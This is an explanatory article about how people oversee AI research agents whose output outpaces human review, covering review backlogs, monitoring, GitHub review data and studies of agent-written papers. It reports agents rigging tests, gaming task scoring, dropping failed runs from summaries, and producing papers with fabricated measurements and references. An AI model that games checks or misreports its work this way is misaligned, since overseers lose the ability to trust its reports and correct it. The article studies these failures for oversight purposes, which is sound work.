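# Human Oversight of AI-Driven Research That Outpaces Human Review

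## What it means to oversee research done by AI agents

Human oversight of AI-driven research means understanding and controlling research that AI systems carry out. AI companies faced this problem early because they handed much of their own research to research agents, which are AI systems that take many research steps in a row (planning, writing code, running experiments, writing up) without a person directing each one. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how this happened at the company, which develops the Claude models. Until 2023, people there wrote the code themselves, and then they began copying short snippets from chatbots. In 2025, agents began writing and editing whole files, and now they run code on their own and pass hours of work to other agents. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase. People still set the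 goals and judge the results, but each person is now responsible for far more work than before and may no longer be able to read it all.

Somebody needs to read an agent's work, or at least the right parts of it, because the agent may misread an instruction or lack context that nobody thought to supply. It may also cheat, for instance by rigging a test so that faulty code passes.

### One contribution, from idea to training run

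The unit to oversee is the contribution. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) defines a contribution as a meaningful piece of research work that changes an organisation's products or beliefs and for which some person or team is accountable. A contribution can be any size, and a single one may take hundreds of agent runs. A finished experiment with its conclusion counts even if no product changes.

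In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) divide AI research into choosing ideas, designing experiments (including the coding), running them and analysing the results. The invented example here follows those stages and continues until the result enters a new model. Suppose a researcher suspects that the laboratory's training text contains too many near-identical web pages, and that filtering them out would make the next model better at mathematics.

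The idea may come from the researcher or from an agent's list of forty candidates. Either way, a person can decide in minutes whether the question is worth the computing time. Anthropic reports that Claude is still much worse than people at choosing goals, though Chan and colleagues mention an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks (standard sets of test problems), in some cases more accurately than human experts. The next step is the design, which specifies how alike two pages must be before the filter drops one, how large a test model to train, and which mathematics benchmark to use for the comparison. The design fits on a page, and a person who reads it before anything runs can still change the comparison easily.

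Then the agent writes the code and launches, say, thirty small training runs. A person could watch the training curves and stop a run that is going badly, but probably nobody watches the whole process. The agent's work leaves a transcript, a stored log of everything it read, wrote and ran and every instruction it received. Human researchers leave no such record, and Chan and colleagues count these logs among the reasons automation might make research easier to oversee. The logs only help if a person or an automated system reviews them.

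Suppose an agent testing a filter leaves four crashed runs out of its analysis, compares the rest, and writes in its summary that the filter adds two points on the benchmark. A person will likely read the summary, but any clue to whether the four runs crashed by chance or because of the filter is in the transcript. If the team accepts the summary, the agent's work has changed what they believe, and that is already a contribution to oversee, even before any code reaches a product.

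To put the filter into use, the agent opens a pull request, a proposed set of changes that others can read, comment on, and either reject or merge into the code everyone uses. Software teams have long done much of their reviewing at this point, and at Anthropic an automated Claude reviewer now checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they merge. But the pull request contains the filter and not the crashed runs, so a reviewer could read every line and still miss the weakest part of the contribution.

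Last, somebody decides whether the next large training run will use the filter. This decision matters more than any earlier one. Bodkin and colleagues note that flaws in a trained model are expensive to fix, because the laboratory has to train again, and that the laboratory may never detect them. By this time, the person deciding may see only one line in a list of accepted changes.

### Understanding and control

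Chan and colleagues define an actor's oversight of a research process as the extent to which the actor understands the process and exercises informed control over it to get the desired outputs, for example by reviewing AI-generated work for errors. A person can understand a process well but have little control over it, or the reverse.

An employee whom Anthropic quotes anonymously seems to have had control of AI agents without understanding their work. The employee describes days when everything breaks for no apparent reason and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." This person could presumably still have stopped the agents or given them another task, but may not have known which ones to stop or why.

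*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) describes the opposite case. An agent managing a cloud deployment detects an anomaly and responds on its own by renting more machines or calling paid diagnostic tools, and the cost becomes visible only after the agent has exceeded its budget. An engineer who reads the log the next morning may understand every step, but it is too late to prevent any of them.

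A laboratory with skilled staff and good monitoring tools may still skip oversight to save money or out of negligence. Chan and colleagues therefore distinguish the capacity for oversight from the oversight people actually achieve. Their "oversight gap" is the difference between the oversight people achieve and the oversight the process needs.

Several activities go by the name of oversight, and they differ in when they happen and who can do them:

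- Reviewing is examining a piece of work before it takes effect, with the power to refuse it. An engineer who reads the filter's pull request and sends it back is reviewing.
- Monitoring is watching work as it happens for signs of trouble. Anthropic, as Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, reports, passes every action of the agents on its most-used internal platform through an automated monitor before the action executes.
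- Steering is setting or changing the direction of the work. The researcher steers by telling the agents, halfway through, to repeat the comparison on a larger model.
- Auditing is checking, from outside the team and often afterwards, whether the work and its safeguards are what the team takes them to be. In Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* the company says it plans to embed third-party evaluators who will verify its safety practices.
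- Being accountable is answering for the result. Bodkin and colleagues put this on whoever directed the work and accepted its results, however much of the work AI performed.

Software can review and monitor, and increasingly it does. Accountability stays with people, including people who have neither reviewed nor monitored anything.

### Too difficult, or too much

The technical literature has discussed the supervision of AI under the name "scalable oversight" since 2016. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Dario Amodei and colleagues, applied the term to the problem of using limited human oversight effectively to align the training of an AI model, that is, to make the model learn what its developers intend. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues described it as the problem of supervising AI that may be better than people at most of the skills a task requires. Bodkin and colleagues quote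 both definitions, the first of which starts from a shortage of human attention and the second from a shortage of human ability.

Work that is too difficult for people to judge is a separate problem from work that is too plentiful for them to review. If nobody on the staff can follow a proof in new mathematics, they can't judge it even if they have nothing else to review. Other work is easy enough to judge piece by piece, but there is too much of it. Anthropic reports that Claude shipped over 800 fixes for one class of errors in April 2026. An engineer who spent half an hour on each fix would need over 400 hours, or about ten working weeks.

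A remedy for one problem may not help with the other. More engineers of the same skill would get through the 800 fixes sooner, but they would be no closer to following the proof. Sampling also helps only with the fixes. If an engineer checks forty of them at random and finds two bad ones, then roughly one in twenty of the rest is probably bad too, though the sample is too small for a precise estimate. Sampling forty proofs wouldn't give an estimate at all if nobody could judge whether each one was correct.

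Overseeing research that outpaces human review is mainly a problem of volume. Bodkin and colleagues argue that volume threatens to overwhelm oversight long before AI produces work beyond expert understanding, though they give no date for either. They say they know of no literature on scaling human oversight to this much output. Foster makes the same distinction from a computer science perspective, saying that a supervisor can follow one agent in detail but not hundreds, and that how a less capable supervisor could oversee a more capable system is a separate question.

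Still, the two problems interact. A reviewer with only ten minutes can't understand a contribution that takes a day to understand. Chan and colleagues warn that researchers who give up hands-on work could, over time, lose the detailed knowledge of their own systems that they need to spot errors. Work can also be hard to review as a whole even when each piece is easy. Foster describes failures in which an agent's individually reasonable decisions compound into an outcome nobody wanted, and a reviewer who checked the decisions one at a time might have approved them all. Anyone who gives the 800 fixes to an AI reviewer then has to assess that reviewer, which may be harder than judging a fix.

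### What "AI leads" means

Claims about how much of its research a laboratory has handed over to AI now often use a scale from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks AI progress, and O\*NET is a database that divides about a thousand American jobs into tasks. Epoch AI similarly divided the work of a leading AI laboratory into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 by how much of it current AI automates.

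| Level | What AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0, not used | Adds nothing | Everything |
| 1, marginal | Occasional lookups, brainstorming, polishing of text | Works as before |
| 2, assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Mostly drives, and reviews everything |
| 3, collaborates | Does large chunks under close direction | Makes the calls and joins the pieces |
| 4, leads | Completes most of the task from a high-level request | Supervises, corrects course, approves outputs |
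| 5, autonomous | Completes the task end to end | Little or nothing |

Anthropic adopted the scale in September 2026 for an index of its own research. Raj reports that the index put 26 percent of the work at level 4 and none at level 5.

The right-hand column matters most for oversight. At level 2 the person "reviews everything", but that phrase doesn't appear from level 3 upwards. At level 4 the person approves outputs, which, as Bodkin and colleagues point out, does not require understanding them. Two researchers whose agents each built the web-page filter from a one-line request could both be at level 4 but understand the result very differently. One might have read the design, asked about the four crashed runs and be able to explain to a colleague why the similarity threshold is set where it is. The other might have seen that the score had gone up and pressed "approve".

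Epoch AI built the scale to track automation, so a figure for work that "AI leads" doesn't show whether people oversee that work well or poorly. People may understand much of that 26 percent very well, but finding out would take a separate test.

The figure is also less reliable than it looks. Epoch AI calls its own ratings "quite subjective". Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic built its index by examining Slack messages and other internal records. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risk.

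The gap between approving and understanding matters for any rule that depends on approval. In 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings among scientists, issued a consensus statement that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. A laboratory whose agents did all their work at level 4 could say that people had approved every output. Approval without comprehension still establishes who is responsible for the filter if it turns out to be a mistake, and it gives that person one more chance to ask about the crashed runs, so Bodkin and colleagues go a little too far in calling it meaningless.

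## The oversight gap: when output exceeds what people can review

As AI agents produce more research, a laboratory's reviewers can work as carefully as ever and still examine a shrinking share of it. Chan and colleagues call the amount of oversight a research process needs its "oversight demand". The oversight gap is the amount by which this demand exceeds the oversight people achieve. More output raises demand, so the gap can widen even if people do as much oversight as before.

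Chan and colleagues track changes in the demand for oversight but do not set its absolute level, because oversight costs money and can slow research, and people disagree about how much of that to accept. The invented example below needs a level for its calculation, so it assumes that every contribution should get half an hour of a person's attention.

### Six hundred contributions and five reviewers

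Suppose a laboratory's agents finish 600 contributions a week. Five people each spend 20 hours a week reviewing them, at two contributions an hour, so together they can review 5 × 20 × 2 = 200 a week, or one third of the total. Reviewing all 600 would take 300 hours a week, which is 200 more than the 100 hours the reviewers have.

If every contribution has to wait for its review, the backlog grows by 400 a week. After four weeks, 1,600 contributions are waiting. If reviewers check 200 a week, oldest first, the newest will wait eight weeks. By the time it is reviewed, the backlog has reached 4,800, and a new contribution will wait 24 weeks. The laboratory may have trained its next model by then, and a reviewer who finally opens the web-page filter and asks about the four crashed runs will be too late to keep the filter out of that model.

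A laboratory would probably do something else long before that. It could hire ten more reviewers, put the other 400 contributions into use unreviewed, or keep the five reviewers and allow ten minutes for each contribution. The last option brings coverage to 100 percent on paper, so coverage alone is a poor measure of oversight.

The result also depends heavily on the assumed half hour per contribution. If 400 of the 600 contributions were routine and needed only five minutes each, those 400 would take about 33 hours. The other 200 would still take 100 hours. The weekly gap would shrink from 200 hours to about 33, but only if reviewers could identify the routine contributions before reading them.

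### Why automation can widen the gap or narrow it

Agents that take over coding and experiments leave researchers more time for review. If the five reviewers each had 30 hours instead of 20, they would cover 300 contributions. Chan and colleagues add that researchers may instead spend the time making models more capable, which raises the demand for oversight. Automation may also produce better oversight tools, and a laboratory can monitor agents continuously, which would be impractical or socially unacceptable with human staff. Models may also eventually make fewer errors than people, so each contribution would need less checking.

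Chan and colleagues offer higher-level programming languages as an analogy. These languages let developers write more complex software than they could in assembly, which is close to the machine's instructions, and the software still behaves roughly as intended. Chan and colleagues concede that compilers, the programs that translate such languages, have rare and subtle bugs. A research agent is much less predictable than a compiler, so the analogy is probably too hopeful for now.

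Several other effects widen the gap. Automation produces more work to review and may also lead a laboratory to employ fewer researchers, which leaves fewer people to review it. Those who stay may become careless under time pressure. Agents may also make more errors than people do, through lack of ability, training data poisoned by an attacker, or reward hacking, where a model scores well on a task without doing what the task's author wanted. If AI progress speeds up, each decision matters more, because the next model could be a larger jump in capability than new models are today. In the extreme case, a handful of people would decide what to develop with few outside checks, so society would have less oversight even if those people understood everything.

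Chan and colleagues don't say which effects will be stronger, and they note how little data exists. Nobody knows, for instance, how often human reviewers miss errors introduced by AI.

### When review sets the pace

If a laboratory insists that people review everything, review sets its pace. In the example, it could double the number of agents and still put only 200 reviewed contributions a week into use. Anthropic explains this with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much a whole process gains when only part of it gets faster:

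S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time taken by the part that gets faster, s is how many times faster that part becomes, and S is the speed-up of the whole. Suppose a project used to take ten weeks, including two weeks of review, and agents now do everything except the review ten times faster. Then p is 0.8 and s is 10. The eight weeks of other work shrink to 0.8, so the project takes 2.8 weeks and S is about 3.6. Even infinitely fast agents would leave the two weeks of review, so S cannot exceed 5.

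Review used to take a fifth of the project's time and now takes 71 percent, which makes it the obvious place to save time. Making the agents a hundred times faster instead of ten would raise the overall speed-up only from 3.6 times to 4.8 times. Keeping them ten times faster and halving the review to one week would raise it to 5.6 times. Reviewers could halve their time by using better tools or by reading less carefully, and the speed-up would be the same either way.

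Amdahl's law applies to a fixed job whose review takes as long as it did before. When laboratories also use agents to start more projects, the backlog calculation is the better guide. Anthropic describes both situations, reporting that human code review has become a bottleneck and that employees now come up with far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company can pursue. It also mentions work that nobody would otherwise have done, such as cleaning up old problems in the code, which also needs review.

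### How much the laboratories produce

Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code it merges into production, counting only lines it can attribute to Claude. The company considers this figure conservative because it can't trace every line Claude wrote, and people didn't write all the remaining lines by hand. Its leaders have publicly given estimates of 90 percent or more, but those included scripts and experimental code. An older outside estimate, in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, also depended heavily on what was counted. It put the share at about 50 percent of merged lines, but probably closer to 90 percent when single-use scripts were included.

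In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since lines of code measure quantity, not quality. In a March 2026 poll of 130 members of its research teams, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with its Mythos Preview model as without any AI, and the company suspects the true gain was somewhat lower. But the increase in code may matter more to reviewers, because they have to read it. If the eightfold and fourfold figures held for the same people, reviewers would have twice as many lines to read per unit of useful work as before.

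Anthropic's 26 percent figure for research led by Claude is for August 2026. Bodkin and colleagues add that the share rises above 90 percent if it includes work on which Claude "collaborates", one level lower on Epoch AI's scale. So, at least by the company's own rating, most of the work was still at a level where people make the decisions along the way.

OpenAI also measures how long its agents run. OpenAI (2026) reported in September that, by mid-August, its research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays of eight hours each for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the total time people worked. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), each researcher was running 5.7 agent-workdays per calendar day by October, eleven times as many as in May. Two thirds of the researchers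 ran four or more agents at once at peak times.

That is about 46 hours of agent activity a day. A researcher who spent an eight-hour day following it would have roughly ten minutes for each hour of agent work. Some of those hours may need little attention, such as those an agent spends watching a training run, but one person can't follow everything as it happens.

A second report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates how often agents complete research tasks on their own:

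| Human time the task would take | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35 percent of those that involved launching them, and 25 percent of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. According to Infobae, OpenAI warns that part of the improvement may come from researchers changing which tasks they delegate. Some of its researchers also complained of "AI slop", poor work that needs close review before anyone scales it up.

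With a success rate of 46 percent, someone has to find out which tasks did not succeed, and an agent's summary may not make that obvious. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the six months before the September report needed at least one human intervention. An intervention means that a person looked at the work at least once while it was under way, but not that the person understood it. Bodkin and colleagues point out that people can also intervene just because an output looks wrong or a run has failed.

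Anthropic's evidence on autonomy has a similar weakness. Anthropic staff have corrected Claude or taken over from it less and less often for a year. On the most open-ended tasks, Claude succeeded in 76 percent of coding sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. But another instance of Claude graded the sessions, and it counted a session as successful if Claude clearly did the task without needing correction. A session with an error that neither the engineer nor the grader detected would therefore count as a success.

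Agents may not account for all of the growth in output either. Fortune (2026) reports that experiments per researcher at OpenAI in mid-August reached their highest level since the company began tracking them in January 2025. eWeek notes that available computing power also grew substantially over the period, so it's hard to isolate the agents' contribution.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that agents manage far shorter tasks in real research than benchmark trends suggest. The length of task that OpenAI's agents complete 80 percent of the time also grew much more slowly from June to October than popular forecasts implied. If he is right, people will stay involved in long projects for longer than many expect. That wouldn't prevent a backlog, however, because agents can overwhelm five reviewers with two-hour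 tasks just as they can with longer ones.

### What happened to review on GitHub

Unlike these laboratory studies, Bodkin and colleagues directly measured how much reviewing people do, using data from GitHub, which hosts most open-source software. Their sample of 224 organisations includes all the public repositories (stores of code) of 179 AI developers and the AI projects of 45 larger organisations. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents came into general use, with the three quarters from October 2025 to June 2026. They gave each pull request eight weeks to collect reviews, so that older ones had no advantage.

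They detected AI-written code by searching for traces that some tools leave, such as a standard line in the description of a change, an agent's account name or a typical name for a branch (a separate line of work on the code). By the last quarter, 17 percent of pull requests had such traces. This is a minimum, because many tools leave none. Among 337 regular contributors, the median amount of submitted code rose by 183 percent between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. It rose by about 130 percent even among those with no detected AI use, so either undetected AI use is common or something else was also driving up output.

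Bodkin and colleagues separately treat 42 "fleet operators", accounts that used automation to submit pull requests in bulk and merged at least 300 in a single quarter. The table compares two months from the study. A pull request counts as reviewed if someone other than its author formally reviewed it.

| Type of pull request | Merged, March 2024 | Reviewed | Merged, March 2026 | Reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
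| No AI detected | 17,417 | 78% | 35,446 | 79% |
| AI detected | none | – | 5,800 | 72% |
| Fleet operators | 745 | 48% | 5,760 | 24% |

Review of ordinary pull requests hardly changed. Those with detected AI use had a review rate typically about eight percentage points lower than the rest. But this difference disappears when Bodkin and colleagues weight each repository by its number of core contributors instead of pull requests, so a few very busy projects may account for it.

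The large drop is among the fleet operators. Even among them, the rate fell less in repositories active throughout the study, to a median of 40 percent. Bodkin and colleagues also didn't check what the fleet accounts submitted or whether AI wrote it. Some of it could be routine updates that no human needs to read.

Overall, the share of merged pull requests with a human review fell only from about 77 to 72 percent between the two months. The number merged without human review rose from about 4,200 to 13,400, because there were many more pull requests and a larger share came from fleet accounts. This count probably matters more than the percentage to anyone worried about faults that slip through.

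The number of human authors in the sample roughly quadrupled between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, while pull requests per author stayed close to seven. Many of the new authors could presumably review as well, so the growth doesn't mean that each reviewer faced three times the work. The example of 600 contributions and five reviewers differs because it assumes a fixed staff.

### Whether fewer comments mean less oversight

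Reviewers also left fewer comments per line of code. In early 2024 they left about four per thousand changed lines on the pull requests they reviewed. By June 2026 the rate had fallen to about 1.4 (36 percent of the earlier level) for pull requests with detected AI use and 1.8 (46 percent) for the others. Bodkin and colleagues say this suggests reviewers were paying less attention, which is reasonable, but there are other explanations.

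One explanation for the lower comment rate is that the code got longer. Two comments on 500 lines is a rate of four per thousand, while the same two comments on 1,000 lines is a rate of two. If the extra lines are boilerplate, the reviewer may have missed nothing. The study's line counts include automatically generated files and files copied from other projects, which few people would read closely. But if the extra lines contain real decisions, the reviewer did give each decision less attention, and the lower rate is a fair sign of that.

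Some review may also have moved to places the study doesn't count. It counts only comments that people attach to particular lines, not the summary text of a review or comments by AI reviewers. A developer who works with an agent may read its code and have faults fixed before opening the pull request. This is oversight, but the study doesn't count it. In 2024 that developer would more often have written the code, and a colleague would have found the faults in public. It's just as possible that the developer read nothing, and GitHub data doesn't show which happened.

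Reviewers may also have commented less because the code improved. Many Anthropic staff thought Claude's code at the company was worse than human code in late 2025 and roughly equal by mid-2026. But equal quality would explain only a return to the old comment rate, and comments fell to a third of that rate. Comments also fell by more than half on pull requests without detected AI use. Undetected AI use could be part of the reason, as could a general change in how people use GitHub. The study has no data between March 2024 and October 2025, so it's unclear whether the fall began before agents became common.

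Most merged pull requests get no line comments. Outside the fleet accounts, people formally reviewed more than 70 percent but left line comments on only 20 to 26 percent. The number of comments was never a close measure of attention, because a reviewer may approve good code without comment whether they studied it for an hour or didn't read it. Bodkin and colleagues accept this limit and treat falling comment rates as a reason for auditors to look more closely, not as proof that understanding has declined.

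People probably now give less attention to each line of open-source AI code, but the evidence doesn't show whether more defects get through. To find out, a laboratory would have to trace its known defects back to the changes that caused them, then compare defects in code that people reviewed with those in code that only software checked. Chan and colleagues propose such "oversight effectiveness retrospectives" and rank them among the most laborious of their metrics. The results would also come late, because people can trace a defect only after someone discovers it.

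### The same bottleneck in other sciences

Other fields are starting to produce ideas faster than they can test them. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls this a validation bottleneck. In one case it describes, the microbiologist José Penadés and his team had spent most of a decade working out how some bacteria spread resistance to antibiotics. An AI agent called Co-Scientist was given the problem but not the unpublished answer, and within two days it ranked their explanation first among five. Penadés could recognise the right answer only because his team had already done the work. A laboratory starting with the five explanations would still have had to test them.

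Such tests often take a fixed amount of time, even in an automated laboratory, because cells need time to grow and chemical reactions need time to finish. Many scientists also already struggle to get enough time in the facilities they need. Checking written output can be slow too. Vivek Natarajan, who helps lead the Co-Scientist project, warns that one invented claim on the tenth page can invalidate an entire output, and that it may take an expert to notice it. In computer security, Anthropic reports that a programme using Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities in its first weeks, and that the bottleneck moved from finding flaws to fixing them.

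Research software is a closer parallel to AI research. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software but can't judge if the* describes a field report by OpenAI and academic partners in which agents updated and sped up ageing scientific programs. Much of the human work shifted from writing the code to verifying its results.

In mathematics, an agent can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program can then check every step. This removes most doubt about whether the proof is correct, but people still have to understand what it means. Thang Luong, who led Google DeepMind's work on the proof-writing agent Aletheia, foresees "proof indigestion", in which breakthroughs arrive faster than people can review them. His colleague Alex Davies can imagine machines making the discoveries while mathematicians try to understand them and choose the next questions.

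Tests in AI research are faster than in biology, but their results can't be checked with the certainty of formal mathematics. Agents can run thirty small training runs without waiting for anything to grow, so their results reach reviewers quickly. No program like Lean can then confirm that a filter really improves a model by two points, or that the agent was right to leave four crashed runs out of the comparison.

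## What review misses, and what an approval is worth

A reviewer's approval is evidence that a contribution is sound. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the reviewer approves faulty contributions. If the reviewer approves everything, an approval still records who is responsible, but it is no evidence that the contribution is sound.

### How far an approval lowers the chance of a fault

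Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, puts a number on this. Call q the share of contributions that are faulty before review, c the share of faulty contributions that the reviewer catches, and f the share of sound contributions that the reviewer wrongly rejects. Then:

P(faulty | approved) = q(1 − c) / [q(1 − c) + (1 − q)(1 − f)]

Suppose that 5 percent of the invented laboratory's 600 weekly contributions, or 30, are faulty, and that the laboratory has enough staff to review all 600. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume also that its reviewers never reject sound work, so f is zero.

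| Share of faults the reviewer catches | Faulty contributions rejected | Faulty contributions approved | Chance that an approved contribution is faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 21 | 9 of 579 | 1.6% |
| 30% | 9 | 21 of 591 | 3.6% |
| None | 0 | 30 of 600 | 5% |

A reviewer who catches 70 percent of the faults cuts the risk to about a third of its original level, while one who catches 30 percent cuts it only to just under three quarters. The laboratory would record "approved" in both cases, so its records would not show how much the review had reduced the risk.

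Rejecting some sound work changes these figures very little. If the reviewer who catches 70 percent of faulty contributions also rejected a tenth of the sound ones, the chance of a fault after approval would rise from 1.6 percent to 1.7 percent. But a high rejection rate doesn't prove that a reviewer is good at spotting faults. If a reviewer rejected 30 percent of contributions at random, 5 percent of those they approved would still be faulty.

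Catch rates also differ by kind of fault. Suppose 20 of the 30 faulty contributions have bugs in their code and the other 10 have faulty analyses, such as the web-page filter comparison from which the agent left out four crashed runs. A reviewer who reads only pull requests might catch 14 of the bugs and none of the bad analyses, so their approval would be some evidence against bugs but none against missing runs. Sixteen faulty contributions would get through, including all 10 with bad analyses, whose share of the faults would rise from a third before review to almost two thirds after it.

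A fault that review misses can also do damage later. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), a study of coding agents, concludes that an agent builds all its later work on any mistake it does not notice. The same study found verified agent code to be nearly as good a base for further work as human code, so a check that catches faults is worth doing.

### Judging the work and judging how it was made

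Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), distinguishes between evaluation focused on an output and evaluation focused on the process behind it. His example is a string theory textbook. To judge its accuracy, someone can check the physics or ask who wrote the book and how. Most people do some of both, and the less they can check the physics, the more they need evidence about the process.

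Carlsmith writes about alignment research, but the distinction also applies to the web-page filter. The code and the summary are the product. Evidence about the process would include the transcript, the agent's record on similar tasks, and whatever the laboratory knows about how training shaped the agent.

People who review a human colleague's work usually have a good deal of process evidence without looking for it. They may have worked with her for years and have reason to think she is trying to get the right answer, so they don't check whether she made up her numbers. Carlsmith points out that this assurance may be harder to get for an AI, and that reviewers then have to be correspondingly better at judging the product. If so, people's long practice of reviewing each other's research isn't enough to show that they can review agents' research.

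Agents write down much more than people do. *Infinity Machine* (2026), which describes an AI research agent that improves itself, reports four incidents in which agents gamed the scoring of their tasks. In two of them, the agents disclosed the exploit in writing before the operator found it in the scores. One listed the loophole under "review risk" in its final message, and the other wrote in its notebook that it intended to use one. Reading what agents write is therefore an easy way to detect cheating, though it would have caught only two of these four incidents, and it depends on agents continuing to write down what they are doing.

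### A paper whose code did something else

Even a careful reviewer cannot find some faults from the finished text alone. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give several examples. They built ResearchArena, a simple set-up in which an agent picks a research idea, runs the experiments and writes the paper. In one paper, Anthropic's agent Claude Code studied whether it makes a difference to repeat or reorder the passes, or separate steps, with which a compiler optimises a program. It wrote that it had tested the passes on 87 benchmark programs, but the stored files supported only 20.

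The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an automated reviewer that reads only manuscripts, gave this paper 5.6 out of 10. Human papers accepted in 2025 by ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, averaged 5.59. The findings may well hold for the 20 programs, but anyone who trusted the text would have thought they had more than four times as much evidence behind them.

Other papers were worse. Kimi Code, an agent from Moonshot AI, wrote one about adapting image models to new data. The paper's code contained fixed benchmark results and produced the "measurements" for each run by drawing random numbers around them. Several of the paper's analyses had no code. For another paper, on dividing processor time among tasks, Kimi Code wrote a real program, but it had bugs and its output files contradicted the method described in the text.

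Zhang and colleagues had three agents each make three attempts in each of 13 fields of computer science, producing 117 papers. The Stanford tool scored each paper on its text. Then all three agents reviewed every paper with access to its code, logs and results, and two of the human researchers jointly inspected each paper and its files.

| | Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Kimi Code (K2.5) |
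|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score on text alone | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Mean score with code and data | 4.60 | 4.51 | 3.38 |
| Papers that did not match their files | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Papers with fabricated references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Papers with too little experimental evidence | 26% | 41% | 82% |

When judged on text alone, Claude Code's papers had an average score between the averages for human papers that ICLR rejected (5.34) and accepted. When the files were also examined, almost all the papers fell below the acceptance threshold, and Zhang and colleagues judge that none of the 117 would meet the standard of a top conference. Codex, OpenAI's agent, had few mismatches partly because it ran small, cautious studies, which often provided too little evidence.

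How much an approval is worth depends heavily on which agent wrote the paper. Suppose a reviewer catches 70 percent of papers that don't match their files and never flags a paper that does match. An approved Codex paper would then have a 1.6 percent chance of a mismatch, an approved Claude Code paper 12 percent, and an approved Kimi Code paper 50 percent. These are older models, and the rates for current ones may be quite different, but a laboratory needs to know its own agents' fault rate to know what its approvals are worth.

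The drop in scores is an imperfect measure of the value of seeing the code, because the reviewers with access to the files were different models from the text-only tool and had instructions to reject any paper whose numbers did not match. Even so, they gave the compiler paper an average of 5.33, and only one of the 117 papers scored higher. By contrast, a Kimi Code paper on privacy got 5.3 for its text and zero from all three reviewers who could see its files. Giving AI reviewers the files sometimes made a large difference and sometimes hardly any, so the human inspection is better evidence.

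### What a text-only acceptance shows

Zhang and colleagues also had the Stanford tool review 200 human papers from ICLR 2025, and they read its reviews to work out whether each one recommended acceptance. It recommended 76 percent of the papers that the conference had accepted and 52 percent of those it had rejected. ICLR accepts about 32 percent of submissions. By Bayes' rule, a recommendation from the tool raises the chance that ICLR accepted the paper from 32 percent to about 41 percent:

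0.32 × 0.76 / (0.32 × 0.76 + 0.68 × 0.52) ≈ 0.41

That gain is small, which is a reason for caution about claims that rest on the same tool. *ScientistTwo* (2026), which presents a system for autonomous research, reports that 72.1 percent of the system's papers met the tool's standard for acceptance. This is well above Claude Code's 41 percent in ResearchArena, and the papers may be better. But the tool also accepts half of the papers that human reviewers reject, and it can't verify that an experiment took place. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) mentions a study in which ten of 37 manuscripts from autonomous systems passed automated review, and human reviewers then found fabricated or unsupported claims in accepted work.

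A much larger experiment supports the same conclusion. Times Higher Education reports that more than 40 researchers, from institutions including MIT and Stanford, followed 936 AI agents across human-run laboratories for 12 weeks. People chose the broad themes, and the agents chose their own hypotheses and published 936 studies. In a blind comparison with recent human preprints, the agents' papers scored higher for experimental rigour, clarity, reproducibility detail and how well the claims fitted the evidence. The human papers scored higher for novelty and significance, and 89 percent of them introduced a new method, concept or problem, compared with 20 percent of the agents' papers.

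The good marks for rigour call for some caution, because the same researchers found that agents often overlooked errors in experimental code and overstated null results (findings of no effect) when evaluation relied on the text alone. In the last week, one laboratory started its own journal, where running the code and data caught flaws that text-only AI review had missed. Times Higher Education doesn't list those flaws, so it's unclear whether they would have changed any conclusions. The agents also corrected each other and publicly retracted some of their own claims, but the researchers concluded that this was not enough to ensure rigour.

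Reviewers may also have the code but not run it. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tested AI code reviewers and found that running code made up only 8 percent of their activity. In one task, every model endorsed a faulty condition because a comment and the description of the change both stated what the code was supposed to do.

### When the code matches and the research is still poor

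*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes two papers produced by agents. Checking these papers against their files would not have helped much. In the researchers' method, "shadow evaluation", they give an agent the central question of a strong paper that is not yet public, then ask that paper's original authors to review the result as they would a conference submission. The agent can't find the answer online, and the reviewers have already spent months on the question.

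Ordinary peer review is a much less reliable test. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference, had two committees judge the same papers. Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that about half the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had repeated the process. This much noise also weakens the ICLR comparison above, since even a perfect judge of quality would often disagree with a conference.

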